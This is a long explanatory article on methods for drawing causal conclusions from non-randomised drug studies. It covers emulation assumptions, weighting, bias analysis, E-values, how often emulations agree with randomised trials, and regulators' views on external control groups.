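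*Are Target Trial Emulations the Gold Standard for Observational Studies* (Pearce, 2023) argues against treating emulation as the universal standard, because other observational methods may suit some questions better and causal conclusions usually draw on many kinds of study. One such method, the self-controlled study, compares periods when a patient was taking a drug with periods when the same patient was not. This removes confounding by anything that stays constant in that patient, such as genes. Self-controlled studies can work well for a sudden reaction to a vaccine, but they can't measure an effect on survival in the same way, because death leaves no later period to compare.

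### The assumptions behind adjustment

Once the design is settled, the analyst has to adjust for the differences between the groups. Let A be 1 for patients who take the drug and 0 for those who do not, and let L be everything recorded about a patient at time zero. As before, Y(1) and Y(0) are the outcomes with and without the drug, and Y is the observed outcome. Adjusting for L gives the causal effect if three assumptions hold.

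Consistency: if A = a, then Y = Y(a)

We assume that the outcome we see in a treated patient is the one the treatment under study would produce. This assumption is doubtful when "treatment" covers several things. In the azithromycin emulations, Y(1) could mean the outcome on any of several doses.

Exchangeability: E[Y(a) | A = 1, L] = E[Y(a) | A = 0, L], for a = 0 and a = 1

Researchers who use routine data to compare treatments assume that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, those who took the drug would have fared the same on average as those who did not, had both groups received the same treatment. This means that no unrecorded factor distorts the comparison. Randomisation makes this true on average without any adjustment for recorded characteristics. In routine data, successful emulation of randomisation is "never guaranteed", according to *Implementation of the trial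 emulation approach in medical research*, because a database may lack a known confounder and researchers may not know of others.

Positivity: 0 < P(A = 1 | L) < 1

Positivity requires that patients of every recorded type have some chance of getting the drug and some chance of not getting it. If every severe case gets the drug, the data contain no untreated severe cases for comparison. Analysts can check positivity in their data, at least roughly, but they cannot check exchangeability, because it concerns the outcomes patients would have had if their treatment had been different.

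### Matching and weighting

If L includes dozens of characteristics, few patients will be alike in all of them. Analysts can instead compare patients with similar propensity scores, where the score is

e(L) = P(A = 1 | L)

In matching, the analyst drops patients who have no partner with a close score. With m pairs, the estimated effect is

(1/m) × Σ (Y of the treated patient − Y of the untreated patient)

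In the example with 2,000 patients, a severe case has a score of 0.7 and a mild case 0.3. There are 300 untreated severe cases and 300 treated mild cases, so the analyst can form 300 severe pairs and 300 mild pairs. About 150 of the 600 matched patients in each group die, or 25%, and the false effect disappears. But the analysis excludes the other 800 patients because they have no match. If the drug had worked better in some patients than others, the result would apply to the matched patients and not necessarily to everyone.

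Inverse-probability weighting keeps everybody. Each treated patient gets the weight 1/e(L) and each untreated patient 1/(1 − e(L)). With n patients in all, the two risks are

risk if everyone took the drug = (1/n) × Σ A × Y / e(L)

risk if nobody did = (1/n) × Σ (1 − A) × Y / (1 − e(L))

The weights work because, among patients with the same L, a proportion e(L) took the drug. If seven in ten took it, we count each of the seven as 10/7 patients so that together they represent all ten. Exchangeability lets us use the seven's outcomes to estimate how the other three would have fared on the drug, positivity prevents division by zero, and consistency means that the seven's recorded outcomes are their outcomes under the treatment we are studying.

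| | Patients | Deaths | Weight | Weighted patients | Weighted deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, severe | 700 | 280 | 1/0.7 = 1.43 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Treated, mild | 300 | 30 | 1/0.3 = 3.33 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Untreated, severe | 300 | 120 | 1/0.3 = 3.33 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Untreated, mild | 700 | 70 | 1/0.7 = 1.43 | 1,000 | 100 |

Both groups now have 500 deaths among 2,000 weighted patients, which is 25%. The risk ratio is 1, as it should be.

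Now suppose nobody recorded severity. Half the patients took the drug, so every patient's estimated score is 0.5 and every weight is 2. The treated group has 620 deaths among 2,000 weighted patients (31%) and the untreated group has 380 (19%). The ratio is still 1.63, so weighting has corrected nothing. If the database recorded age and sex, and these were similar in the two groups, the usual table of patient characteristics would look reassuring. Something like this may have happened with digoxin, where propensity matching brought the risk ratio for death down to 1.18 but not to the trials' 0.99.

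Weighting can also become unstable. If 99% of severe cases take the drug, each untreated severe case has a weight of 100, so one death among them counts as 100.

In studies of long-term treatment, matching patients once at time zero cannot deal with confounders that change later, as Hansford and colleagues point out. Suppose rising blood pressure leads some patients to stop a drug and also raises their risk of a stroke. An analyst estimating the per-protocol effect must take those later readings into account. But the drug itself may have changed them, and if so, holding blood pressure constant would hide part of the drug's effect. Analysts can avoid this by recalculating the weights at each stage of follow-up.

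### Looking for confounding that nobody recorded

One check is a negative control, an outcome that the drug should not affect. If hormone users appear to have less pneumonia or brain cancer than non-users, the groups probably differ in some other way. The flu vaccine studies described earlier failed a similar test when they found an apparent benefit outside the flu season. The control can also be a treatment that is given for similar reasons but is not expected to affect the outcome.

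Hernán and Robins also suggest the reverse comparison, between women who stop taking hormones and women who continue. If starting and stopping therapy both appear to lower the risk of a disease, at least one of the comparisons is probably unfair.

An association between a treatment and a negative control outcome is stronger evidence of confounding than the lack of one is evidence against it, because a negative control detects only the confounding it shares with the real comparison. For instance, the severity of pneumonia strongly affects deaths in hospital but may have little to do with later skin cancer. Finding no link between the drug and skin cancer would therefore not show that the groups had equally severe pneumonia.

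Quantitative bias analysis puts numbers on a suspected error. Suppose an unrecorded factor multiplies the risk of death by R, and is present in a proportion p₁ of treated patients and p₀ of untreated patients. If the drug does nothing, this factor alone produces a risk ratio of

(1 + p₁(R − 1)) / (1 + p₀(R − 1))

In the example, severe cases are four times as likely to die, so the result is (1 + 0.7 × 3) / (1 + 0.3 × 3) = 3.1/1.9 = 1.63. Dividing the observed ratio by 1.63 gives the true ratio, 1. The correction is exact only because we know the inputs. An analyst who guessed that 60% of treated and 40% of untreated patients were severe cases would get a corrected ratio of 1.28 and still conclude that the drug was harmful. Reviewing the medical charts of a sample of patients would give a better estimate of these percentages than guessing.

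The same approach can correct recording errors. If the records include a proportion s of real events and show false events for a proportion f of people who had none, the true risk is (recorded risk − f) / (s − f). In the earlier example, s was 1 and f was 0.05, so the formula corrects the recorded risks of 14.5% and 24% to the true risks of 10% and 20%.

### The E-value and what it does not prove

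Often nobody knows enough about the missing factor to choose those inputs. The E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced in 2017, answers a different question: how strong would unrecorded confounding have to be to explain the whole result? Let R₁ be the risk ratio linking the missing factor to treatment and R₂ the one linking it to the outcome, after adjustment for everything recorded. The most that such a factor can multiply the observed ratio is

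R₁ × R₂ / (R₁ + R₂ − 1)

If both links have the same strength E, this becomes E² / (2E − 1). Setting it equal to the observed risk ratio RR and solving for E gives

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a ratio below 1, the analyst first takes its reciprocal. The example's ratio of 1.63 has an E-value of about 2.65. An unrecorded factor that was 2.65 times as common among treated patients and multiplied the risk of death by 2.65 could be just strong enough to explain the result. The lower end of the confidence interval, 1.39, has an E-value of about 2.13, so a factor with both associations at that strength could make the result compatible with no effect.

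A large E-value doesn't rule out such a factor. Severity is one in the example, although only one of its two links exceeds 2.65. It is 2.33 times as common among treated patients and multiplies the risk of death by four. Together, these links could produce a ratio of up to 1.75, more than enough to explain 1.63. Checking only whether a factor is 2.65 times as common among treated patients would wrongly exclude severity.

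The calculation also uses only the risk ratio, so two studies with the same ratio get the same E-value even if one measured severity carefully and the other ignored it. The E-value covers only confounding. The 77% reduction in the odds of lung cancer among long-term statin users has an E-value of about 8, if we treat the odds ratio as a risk ratio. No plausible confounder is that strong, yet the reduction disappeared once researchers corrected time zero and excluded existing users. Digoxin's matched ratio of 1.18 has an E-value of only about 1.64, so a fairly modest unrecorded difference could explain it.

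### Instrumental variables

An instrumental variable offers a way round unrecorded confounding. It is something that changes a patient's chance of getting the drug but has no other connection with the outcome. Suppose similar patients go to one of two hospitals depending on where they live. Doctors at the first give the drug to 60% of patients and doctors at the second to 40%, and the death rates are 24% and 25%. The estimated effect is the difference in deaths divided by the difference in treatment:

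(0.24 − 0.25) / (0.60 − 0.40) = −0.05

By this calculation, the drug prevents five deaths per 100 patients. The figure applies to patients whose treatment depends on which hospital they attend, and it holds only if the first hospital would treat every patient the second would treat.

The method replaces one untestable assumption with another. If better nursing at the first hospital prevents one death per 100 patients, nursing explains the entire result and the drug has no effect. The analyst divides by 0.2, which multiplies any such difference between the hospitals by five in the final estimate.

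### Registering the protocol

Researchers using any of these methods can still try several analyses and report the most favourable. Publicly registering the protocol before the analysis makes later changes visible. According to the systematic review *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, only 35% of target trial emulations are registered. In the review's own sample, 16 of 49 studies reported using guidance on how to write up their results.

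*Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*, by Cashin, Hansford and colleagues, provides a 21-item checklist for reporting these studies. The items include registration and a description of both the target trial and its emulation. They advise against using the phrase "emulated trial" in an abstract because readers may mistake the study for a randomised trial. The checklist improves reporting, but its developers say it is not a tool for judging bias.

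Registering a protocol is a weaker safeguard for a study of routine data than for a trial, because the outcomes may already be in the database. A researcher can run the analysis first and register the protocol afterwards, and the register will show only the filing date. The comparison can also be confounded even if the protocol was registered before the analysis.

### What the M14 guideline asks for

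The ICH guideline M14, final in the United States since March 2026, brings much of this together for non-randomised safety studies. ENCePP's *ICH M14 guideline published* (2025), a notice from the EU's network of drug-safety research centres, calls it the first harmonised guidance of its kind. The text that EMA published uses "should" for recommendations, not requirements. Researchers should:

- start from the safety question and then look for suitable data, instead of shaping the question to fit a database they already have;
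- test whether a database is suitable without comparing outcomes between treatment groups, and keep a record that they did not do so;
- justify the comparison group and choose the start of follow-up so as to avoid immortal time, for which target trial emulation is one suggested approach;
- check that the codes for treatments, outcomes and main confounders are accurate, for example by requiring a record of adrenaline treatment as well as a code for a severe allergic reaction;
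- set out the analysis in enough detail for others to repeat it, including the planned checks for bias;
- report any departures from the plan, and identify and justify analyses added after seeing the data.

M14 also encourages researchers to register the protocol publicly. If no existing database is good enough, it directs them to alternatives such as collecting new data.

The ICH M14 guideline leaves much of the detail to other documents. IQWiG, the German institute that assesses the benefits of treatments, questioned in its *Comments on ICH M14 Guideline on plan, design and analysis* (2024) why the draft put HARPER, a detailed protocol template, beyond its scope. The final version still excludes HARPER but suggests it as a model where a regulator has no specific format. M14 does not cover randomised trials, single-arm trials or studies with external comparison groups, and it gives no advice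 on when a safety question needs a trial.

FDA considers the recommendations applicable to studies of effectiveness too. Following them does not by itself meet the US legal test for effectiveness.

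## How often do non-randomised studies agree with randomised trials?

Researchers can test non-randomised methods on questions that randomised trials have also addressed, then compare the answers. This is the most direct check available, although trial results are an imperfect benchmark because they have their own margin of error.

### Hormone therapy and heart disease

The best-known disagreement concerns hormone therapy after the menopause. A 1998 analysis that Suissa cites pooled the non-randomised studies and found that women taking oestrogen with progestin had a 34% lower risk of coronary heart disease (relative risk 0.66, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.84). In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, which had randomised more than 16,000 women to this combination or a placebo, found a higher risk (hazard ratio 1.29, 1.02 to 1.63).

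The earlier studies had mostly enrolled existing users who, as *Point* explains, were past the first years of treatment, when the risk was highest. *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments* (Hernán, Alonso and colleagues, 2008) is the re-analysis mentioned earlier. It compared women who started treatment with women who did not in the Nurses' Health Study, one of the studies that had suggested a benefit. The hazard ratio was 1.42 (0.92 to 2.20) in the first two years and 0.96 (0.78 to 1.18) over the whole follow-up. The apparent protection had gone, although 0.96 is still well below the trial's 1.29.

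Hernán and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to length of follow-up and time since menopause. In their analysis, the hazard ratio was 0.84 for women within ten years of menopause and 1.12 for the others. The trial showed a similar pattern. *Advances in hormone replacement therapy* reports relative risks of 0.89 for women less than ten years past menopause, 1.22 for those 10 to 19 years past it and 1.71 for those at least 20 years past it. Women in ordinary care usually start hormones around menopause, but 67% of the trial's participants were over 60, according to *Contemporary menopausal hormone therapy and risk of cardiovascular disease* (Johansson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024).

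So design errors seem to explain part of the disagreement, and real differences between the women seem to explain another part. The second explanation is less secure because chance could account for the difference between 0.84 and 1.12, and the researchers already knew the trial's result. Johansson and colleagues also ran their own emulation, using Swedish registers covering 919,614 women aged 50 to 58. In the two years after women started oral oestrogen with progestin, the hazard ratio for ischaemic heart disease was 1.21 (1.00 to 1.46). That fits an early rise in risk but gives no sign of protection in women near the menopause.

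### Thirty-two trials copied in insurance claims

RCT-DUPLICATE, an FDA-funded project at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, used one method to emulate 30 completed trials and two that were still running. Its results appear in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023). The data came from three US insurance claims databases (Optum, MarketScan and Medicare). Most of the trials tested drugs for diabetes, heart disease or blood clots, and a few tested drugs for osteoporosis, asthma or COPD.

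The researchers picked trials that claims data could plausibly copy. The data had to record the treatment, the comparator, the outcome, the main eligibility criteria and the main confounders. The confounders had to be balanced after propensity score matching, and the matched groups had to be large enough for the emulation to have at least as much statistical power as the trial. The researchers then registered each protocol before comparing outcomes between treatments. They studied new users and sought balance on more than 100 characteristics. Ten trials had used a placebo, which the researchers replaced with new users of another drug that they did not expect to affect the outcome.

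One measure of agreement was the standardised difference, which compares the gap between two results with their combined margin of error:

z = (θ_trial − θ_emulation) / √(σ²_trial + σ²_emulation)

Here θ is usually the logarithm of the hazard ratio and σ is its standard error. A trial and its emulation agree if z lies between −1.96 and 1.96. The hazard ratio was 0.87 in LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug, and 0.82 in its emulation, which gives z = 0.90.

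Another measure was whether the trial and its emulation supported the same conclusion about statistical significance. Nineteen of the trials aimed to show non-inferiority, meaning a drug is not worse than its comparator by more than a set margin. For these, the researchers counted partial agreement if the emulation met the same margin, even if it also suggested the drug was better.

After seeing how hard some trials were to copy, the researchers also divided the pairs into 16 closer and 16 looser emulations.

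| Measure | All 32 | 16 closer | 16 looser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation between trial and emulation results (1 is a perfect straight-line relationship) | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Standardised difference within ±1.96 | 75% | 88% | 69% |
| Emulation's estimate inside the trial's 95% confidence interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Same conclusion on significance, fully or partly | 75% | 94% | 56% |

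Even perfect emulations would sometimes disagree with their trials by chance. If both studies in every pair had the same true effect, about 95% of pairs would pass the standardised difference test. If the two studies were also equally precise, the emulation's estimate would fall inside the trial's confidence interval about 83% of the time. The closer emulations therefore did about as well as perfect ones would, and the looser ones did clearly worse.

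The correlations are sensitive to outliers. Wang and Schneeweiss report that removing one or two possible outliers moved the overall figure to anywhere between 0.44 and 0.86. The most extreme pair is RECORD1, a trial of a drug to prevent blood clots, with a hazard ratio of 0.25 in the trial and 0.17 in the emulation. Recalculating from the published results without RECORD1 gives a correlation of about 0.53 overall and 0.68 among the closer emulations. Much of the contrast between the original correlations, 0.93 for the closer emulations and 0.53 for the others, comes from this single pair. The percentages in the table depend far less on it and are still higher for the closer emulations.

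The results before and after matching show how much the adjustment achieved. In the emulation of EMPA-REG, another diabetes trial, matching moved the hazard ratio from 0.63 to 0.83, close to the trial's 0.86. In the emulation of ONTARGET, a trial of blood pressure drugs, matching on more than 100 characteristics moved the ratio from 0.68 to 0.83, which closed only about half the gap to the trial's 1.01.

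Most of the trials had already reported, so the researchers could in principle have adjusted their designs to match the known results. They could not do so for the two ongoing trials, CAROLINA and PRONOUNCE, and both emulations later agreed with their trials on all three yes-or-no measures. CAROLINA is the better test because PRONOUNCE, which compared the heart risks of two prostate cancer drugs, had a 95% confidence interval from 0.59 to 2.79, wide enough to include almost any plausible prediction.

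### Which design differences mattered

Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, examined the 29 pairs with usable hazard ratios. The gaps between trials and emulations were about 1.9 times as widely spread as chance alone would make them. Three features of the trials brought that figure down to 1.003, leaving almost no excess variation:

- Treatment started in hospital, where claims do not record drugs.
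- Patients had to stop some of their existing treatment at randomisation, which doctors would rarely ask of them in ordinary care.
- The drug took a long time to work, and patients in ordinary care often stopped taking it too soon.

The broader label of "close emulation" reduced the figure only to 1.72.

This analysis was exploratory. Heyard and colleagues considered ten features, which allowed 1,024 models for only 29 pairs. They used cross-validation (checking each model on pairs left out of the fitting) to limit the risk of finding patterns by luck. Even so, only two of the 29 trials started treatment in hospital, and only two had a delayed effect. Five of the six trials in which patients stopped existing treatment were in asthma or COPD. The apparent effect of stopping treatment could therefore be confounded by something else about lung disease, such as claims that record its severity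 badly.

### A wider set of 106 pairs

*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, a systematic review published in the BMJ in May 2026, compares 106 pairs of emulations and trials from 49 studies, including 29 pairs from RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation between their results was 0.58 (0.43 to 0.69), and 79% of pairs had a standardised difference within the range expected from chance. In the 62 pairs with closer emulation, these figures were 0.83 and 87%. A July 2026 correction fixed errors in the extracted data and removed one pair, but barely changed the results.

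The review also calculated a ratio of ratios, which is the emulation's result divided by the trial's. The average was 0.97 (0.92 to 1.03), so on average the emulations' results were neither much higher nor much lower than the trials'. In the 50 pairs that used claims data, the ratio was 0.89 (0.81 to 0.98). A ratio below 1 means that the emulation found relatively fewer events on the treatment than the trial did, which the review calls an underestimate of the treatment effect. If a drug's hazard ratio is 0.80 in a trial, an emulation with this error would find about 0.71, making the drug look more beneficial than it is. For respiratory outcomes the error was in the opposite direction, with a ratio of 1.20, though only five pairs contributed.

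The average ratio stayed between 0.95 and 1.01 in the sensitivity analyses. Leaving out all the RCT-DUPLICATE pairs left it at 0.97. Because some studies supplied many pairs, the reviewers also repeated the analysis with just one pair from each study. The ratio was 1.01 when they chose the pair that agreed best and 0.98 when they chose the one that agreed worst. The share of variation beyond chance fell from 42% to 20% with the best pairs and rose to 48% with the worst. Picking the best match from each study would produce such a fall anyway, though the reviewers read it as a sign of greater consistency.

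The wider set only partly supports the explanation that Heyard and colleagues proposed. Emulations agreed less well with their trials when the drug had a delayed effect, and starting treatment in hospital also remained in the reviewers' final model. Stopping existing treatment showed no association with agreement. The final model explained only about 10% of the variation between pairs. That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, because it counts chance variation as unexplained, but much of the disagreement still has no known cause.

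### Averages, wide intervals and single studies

Individual studies can be far off even when the average ratio is near 1, because errors in opposite directions cancel. In SAVOR-TIMI, a diabetes trial, the hazard ratio was 1.00 in the trial and 0.81 in the emulation. In IMPACT, a COPD trial, it was 0.85 in the trial and 1.13 in the emulation. The first emulation's ratio was 19% too low and the second's was 33% too high, but their geometric average error is only about 4%. A regulator judging one drug has to consider how large the error in a single study could be. Across RCT-DUPLICATE, the mean difference was almost zero, but the range covering about 95% of pairs included differences between the two hazard ratios of a factor of nearly 1.5 in either direction. In the BMJ review, 17% of pairs differed by more than a factor of 1.43.

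Studies can also easily "agree" when their results are imprecise. In *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, Hong, Jansen and colleagues (2021) compared pooled trial results with pooled results from non-randomised studies that were not designed as emulations. One pair compared newer and older anticoagulants in atrial fibrillation. The odds of a clot were 86% lower on the newer drugs in the trials and 9% lower in the non-randomised studies. The difference between these results is not statistically significant, because the trials' interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.01 to 1.3.

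Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in 79.7% of their 74 pairs, close to the 79% in the BMJ review. But the two estimates differed by more than a factor of 1.43 in 43.2% of their pairs, compared with 17% in the review. Significance tests alone would make ordinary non-randomised studies look as reliable as emulations, even though large differences from the trials were far more common among the ordinary studies.

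### Trials chosen because researchers could copy them

The selection of trials in RCT-DUPLICATE makes the method look better than it is, because the project excluded trials if claims data do not record their confounders or outcomes. Claims data would probably do worst on those questions. Wang and Schneeweiss call their sample "highly selected" and note that many tightly controlled trials cannot be emulated in a database. Regulators would also like real-world evidence on many questions that will never have a trial to check it against. The BMJ review is broader, but 93% of its pairs concern drugs, and only two pairs concern medical devices.

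Agreement can also be overstated when researchers already know the trial's result. Most emulations are unregistered, and researchers whose emulation did not match a published trial result may never have published it. The review contrasts its findings with a study by Hemkens and colleagues of non-randomised research published before the corresponding trials. In 16 comparisons, the non-randomised studies overestimated effects on mortality by 31% on average. Those studies were not explicit emulations, so poorer design may explain some of the difference. A large set of emulations completed before the trials reported would be a fairer test. RCT-DUPLICATE has begun to predict the results of seven trials in this way.

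### A different question, or a wrong answer?

Defenders of emulation reply that two studies can disagree because they answer different questions. The hazard ratio was 0.59 in HORIZON-PFT, a trial of an osteoporosis drug with a delayed effect, and 0.72 in its emulation. For drugs with delayed effects, median follow-up on treatment was 4 to 18 months in the emulations and 24 to 36 months in the trials. We would expect shorter treatment to produce a smaller benefit, and the emulations may correctly describe ordinary care.

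This reply has limits. IMPACT required patients to stop their existing inhalers, which may have made some of them temporarily worse and exaggerated the benefit of the new treatment. That could explain why an emulation would find a smaller benefit or none. It explains less well why the emulation found significant harm, which could also appear if doctors gave the stronger treatment to sicker patients. In emulations of three diabetes trials, including SAVOR-TIMI, much cheaper drugs stood in for the placebo, and the researchers expected differences in wealth to distort the comparison, so the likely problem there is confounding. Wang and Schneeweiss accept that differences in the question, bias and chance are hard to separate. Even if an emulation answers its own question correctly, a regulator who needs the answer to the trial's question still does not have it.

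Trials also disagree with each other. EINSTEIN-DVT and EINSTEIN-PE tested the anticoagulant rivaroxaban in patients with clots in the deep veins and the lungs respectively. The trials' hazard ratios were 0.68 (0.44 to 1.04) and 1.12 (0.75 to 1.68), while the emulations found 0.75 and 0.67. The second emulation therefore fails RCT-DUPLICATE's standardised-difference test, although its result closely matches the first trial's. The two trials' intervals overlap widely, so chance alone could explain the difference between them. Chance in the trial results may likewise explain some of the emulations' failures. But chance should make only about 5% of pairs fail this test, and more than 20% failed in both large collections.

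### How the verdict depends on the measure

Regulators often look for two studies that each show a benefit. Under this "two-trials rule", an emulation replicates a trial if both results are statistically significant in the same direction or, for non-inferiority, if both meet the margin. *Assessing the replicability of RCTs in RWE emulations* (Köppe, Micheloud and colleagues, 2025) applied this rule and a newer measure, the sceptical p-value, to 29 of the RCT-DUPLICATE pairs. The sceptical p-value is based on a hypothetical sceptic whose prior belief in no effect is just strong enough to make the trial unconvincing, and it tests whether the emulation's result conflicts with that belief. Unlike the two-trials rule, it directly accounts for effect sizes and the studies' relative precision.

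Both methods counted the same 20 pairs (69%) as successful replications. Of the same 29 pairs, 23 pass the standardised difference test. Those totals look similar, but the standardised difference gives the opposite verdict on nine pairs, including these four:

| Trial | Emulation's hazard ratio | Trial's hazard ratio | Standardised difference | Two-trials rule and sceptical p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
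| SAVOR-TIMI | 0.81 (0.76 to 0.86) | 1.00 (0.89 to 1.12) | Disagree | Replicated |
| ONTARGET | 0.83 (0.77 to 0.90) | 1.01 (0.94 to 1.09) | Disagree | Replicated |
| DAPA-CKD | 0.80 (0.52 to 1.26) | 0.61 (0.51 to 0.72) | Agree | Not replicated |
| PRONOUNCE | 1.35 (0.94 to 1.93) | 1.28 (0.59 to 2.79) | Agree | Not replicated |

For SAVOR-TIMI, the trial and its emulation both show that the drug is not unacceptably worse than its comparator, so a regulator asking only that question would reach the same decision from either. A regulator relying on the emulation might also conclude, wrongly, that the drug prevents heart attacks and strokes. The emulation of DAPA-CKD, a kidney disease trial, is too imprecise either to contradict the trial or to show that the drug works. The PRONOUNCE trial and its emulation have nearly identical results, but the pair cannot count as a replication because the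 trial found no significant benefit to replicate.

A high correlation does not show that two sets of results agree, either. If every emulation doubled the logarithm of the trial's hazard ratio, so that 0.80 became 0.64, the correlation would be 1 but every estimate of benefit would be too large. *The replicability of real-world evidence*, a 2026 study of surgery for shoulder fractures, compared results from two German health insurers' records, without a randomised trial. The correlation across 11 outcomes was 0.97, yet only seven counted as replicated by the sceptical p-value.

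## What can replace a missing control group?

The emulations in the previous section took both groups of patients from the same databases. A single-arm trial has its own treated patients and lacks only the comparison group. An external control is a comparison group taken from a registry, an earlier trial or another source outside the trial. At an EMA workshop in November 2025, Miguel Hernán described adding one as "emulating half of the target trial".

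### Why some trials have no control group

Some diseases are too rare for a randomised trial to reliably detect even a large benefit. Suppose researchers can find only 30 people with a disease, and a drug doubles one-year survival from 30% to 60%. If they randomise 15 people to each group, the trial has less than a 50% chance of producing a statistically significant result.

In other cases, patients or doctors refuse randomisation because the disease is fatal and has no good treatment, or because a convincing placebo would require surgery. In its draft guideline on external control arms based on real-world data, the MHRA (2025) also recognises that a randomised trial may cause significant delay.

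A very large expected effect is another reason. If almost everyone with a disease dies within a year and 12 of 20 treated patients survive that long, the exact death rate without the drug hardly matters. Even if 10% would have survived anyway, the probability of 12 or more survivors by chance is less than one in ten million. If about half would have survived anyway, 12 survivors would be unremarkable, and any conclusion about the drug would depend on how accurately researchers can estimate survival without it.

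### The available substitutes

Each patient's own earlier course can serve as the comparison. This removes differences between people, but it works only if the disease would have continued as before without the treatment. Suppose people with epilepsy average ten seizures a month and a trial admits them just after a month with 14. Their next month will probably be nearer the average, and a return to ten would be a fall of almost 30% even if the drug did nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

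Cancer trials without a control group often use a fixed response threshold instead. Tumours seldom shrink without treatment, so shrinkage in a single-arm trial is good evidence that the drug acts on the tumour, though not that patients live longer. If existing drugs also shrink some tumours, the company sets in advance a response rate that the new drug must beat. That rate comes from earlier patients' results, so the threshold is an external control summarised as a single number.

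A natural-history cohort follows people with the disease who did not receive the new drug, often for years. It is most useful for rare inherited diseases with a predictable course. The control arm of an earlier trial usually offers better measurements and stricter eligibility criteria, but its patients may have received older care. A registry can supply patients treated at the same time as those in the trial, although clinics may have examined them less often and less consistently.

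The MHRA defines a real-world external control as patient-level data, meaning a separate record for each patient. With only a published survival rate, researchers can't remove people who could never have entered the trial, and removing them can change the result completely.

### How a 15-point gain becomes two

Suppose 60% of patients in a single-arm trial are alive after one year, compared with 45% in a registry. The drug appears to raise survival by 15 percentage points. But the trial admitted only patients in good general condition, and the registry includes everyone:

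| Registry patients | Share of registry | Alive after one year |
|---|---|---|
| In good condition | 70% | 58% |
| Too ill for the trial | 30% | 15% |
| All | 100% | 0.7 × 58% + 0.3 × 15% = 45% |

Among patients like those in the trial, survival was 58% without the drug, compared with 60% in the trial, so the apparent gain is two percentage points. In a trial of 100 people, the 95% confidence interval around 60% runs from about 50% to 70%, so this is not good evidence of any gain. The researchers can make this comparison only because the registry recorded each patient's condition.

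Care can also change over time. If the registry patients fell ill five years before the trial, and better nursing has since raised survival among fitter patients from 58% to 63%, a drug that appears to raise their survival by two percentage points actually leaves it three points below what current care achieves without the drug. The MHRA therefore prefers controls whose data were collected during the trial or, failing that, recent ones.

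Outcomes may be measured differently in the two groups. Suppose every patient's cancer starts growing three months after treatment begins. A trial that scans patients every two months finds the growth at month four, while a clinic that scans registry patients every six months finds it at month six. The registry patients seem to go two months longer without progression, which makes the drug look worse than it is. The error can also favour the drug, for example if a doctor who knows that a patient received it rates her symptoms as milder than they are.

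The choice of when to start follow-up can create immortal time, as in other non-randomised studies. Suppose 100 patients relapse, ten die within a month and 45 are alive a year after relapse. A registry that counts from relapse reports 45% survival. A trial that enrols patients one month after relapse can recruit only from the 90 who are still alive. Even if the drug has no effect, 45 of those 90, or 50%, will be alive a year after relapse, so the trial appears five percentage points better. At EMA's workshop, Laurent Azoulay, an epidemiologist at McGill University, said that follow-up of the outside patients must start when the hypothetical target trial would have randomised them. That moment can be hard to identify when patients go through several treatments.

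### Adding outside patients to a small control group

In a mixed design, researchers randomise some patients to a control group and supplement it with patients from outside the trial. More participants can then receive the drug, and the researchers can check whether the two sets of controls had similar outcomes.

A power prior is one way to combine them. It is a Bayesian method, which means that it updates an initial range of beliefs about an unknown quantity as data come in. Let θ be the survival rate without the drug. Then

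updated belief about θ ∝ (likelihood of the trial controls' results) × (likelihood of the outside patients' results)^a × initial belief about θ

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The discount parameter a lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the analyst ignores the outside patients, and at 1 each of them counts as much as a patient in the trial. If x of n trial controls and x₀ of n₀ outside patients survive, and the initial belief carries almost no weight, the estimate of θ is about

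(x + a × x₀) / (n + a × n₀)

Suppose the trial in the example had randomised 50 patients to a control group, and 29 of them survived (58%). The researchers then add 200 unselected registry patients, of whom 90 survived (45%). Survival on the drug is still 60%.

| Discount parameter a | Effective number of controls | Estimated survival without the drug | Standard error of that estimate | Apparent gain from the drug |
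|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 58.0% | 7.0 points | 2.0 points |
| 0.25 | 100 | 51.5% | 5.0 points | 8.5 points |
| 1 | 250 | 47.6% | 3.2 points | 12.4 points |

Borrowing makes the estimate look more precise while moving it further from the truth. Some methods automatically reduce the weight a when the two control groups differ, but they cannot detect a difference reliably when the randomised group is small. In this example, a gap as large as that between 58% and 45% would arise by chance about one time in ten even if the two populations had the same survival. An analyst who tested at the usual 5% level would find no significant difference and might borrow in full. The registry patients need to be comparable before borrowing, so the analyst should first remove those too ill for the trial.

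### What regulators ask for

FDA's 2023 draft guidance on externally controlled trials warns that in many situations an external control is unlikely to demonstrate effectiveness credibly, and that companies should then choose another design, however rare the disease. External controls are most likely to be credible when the disease has a well-understood course and does not improve without treatment. FDA expects companies to choose the control group and analysis before the trial begins, and to submit patient-level data for the treated and control groups.

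MHRA also prefers a fully powered randomised trial, but its draft does not rule out external controls for any general category of situation. If the data are convincing enough, MHRA can approve a drug even if it would have preferred another design. It requires more convincing data where a randomised trial would have been possible.

Both agencies want the control group chosen early because a company that already knows its trial results could pick the database whose patients had the worst survival. MHRA allows a company to add an external control later if it has a legitimate reason, such as a suitable new dataset, and explains how it chose among the alternatives. MHRA also suggests repeating the comparison with two or more control groups. Similar results are reassuring if the control groups have different weaknesses, but if neither database records how ill patients were, both comparisons may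 be wrong in the same direction.

Statistical significance means less in these comparisons than in a randomised trial, and MHRA warns that a significant result may not in itself give confidence that an effect is real. Participants in EMA's workshop questioned whether p-values are still meaningful in this setting, and some suggested making the comparisons purely descriptive. Participants also noted that a company often can't name every variable for its analysis before it has seen how a database is organised. One proposal was to set the rules for choosing variables in advance instead, and another was to have an independent committee review the data.

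MHRA prefers mixed designs, which combine a small randomised control group with patients from outside the trial, over an external control alone. It says that combining the two sets of controls would be hard to justify if their results were very different. EMA's *Concept Paper on the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) leaves out mixed designs because they involve a different setting, in which randomisation is possible. EMA will cover them in separate documents.

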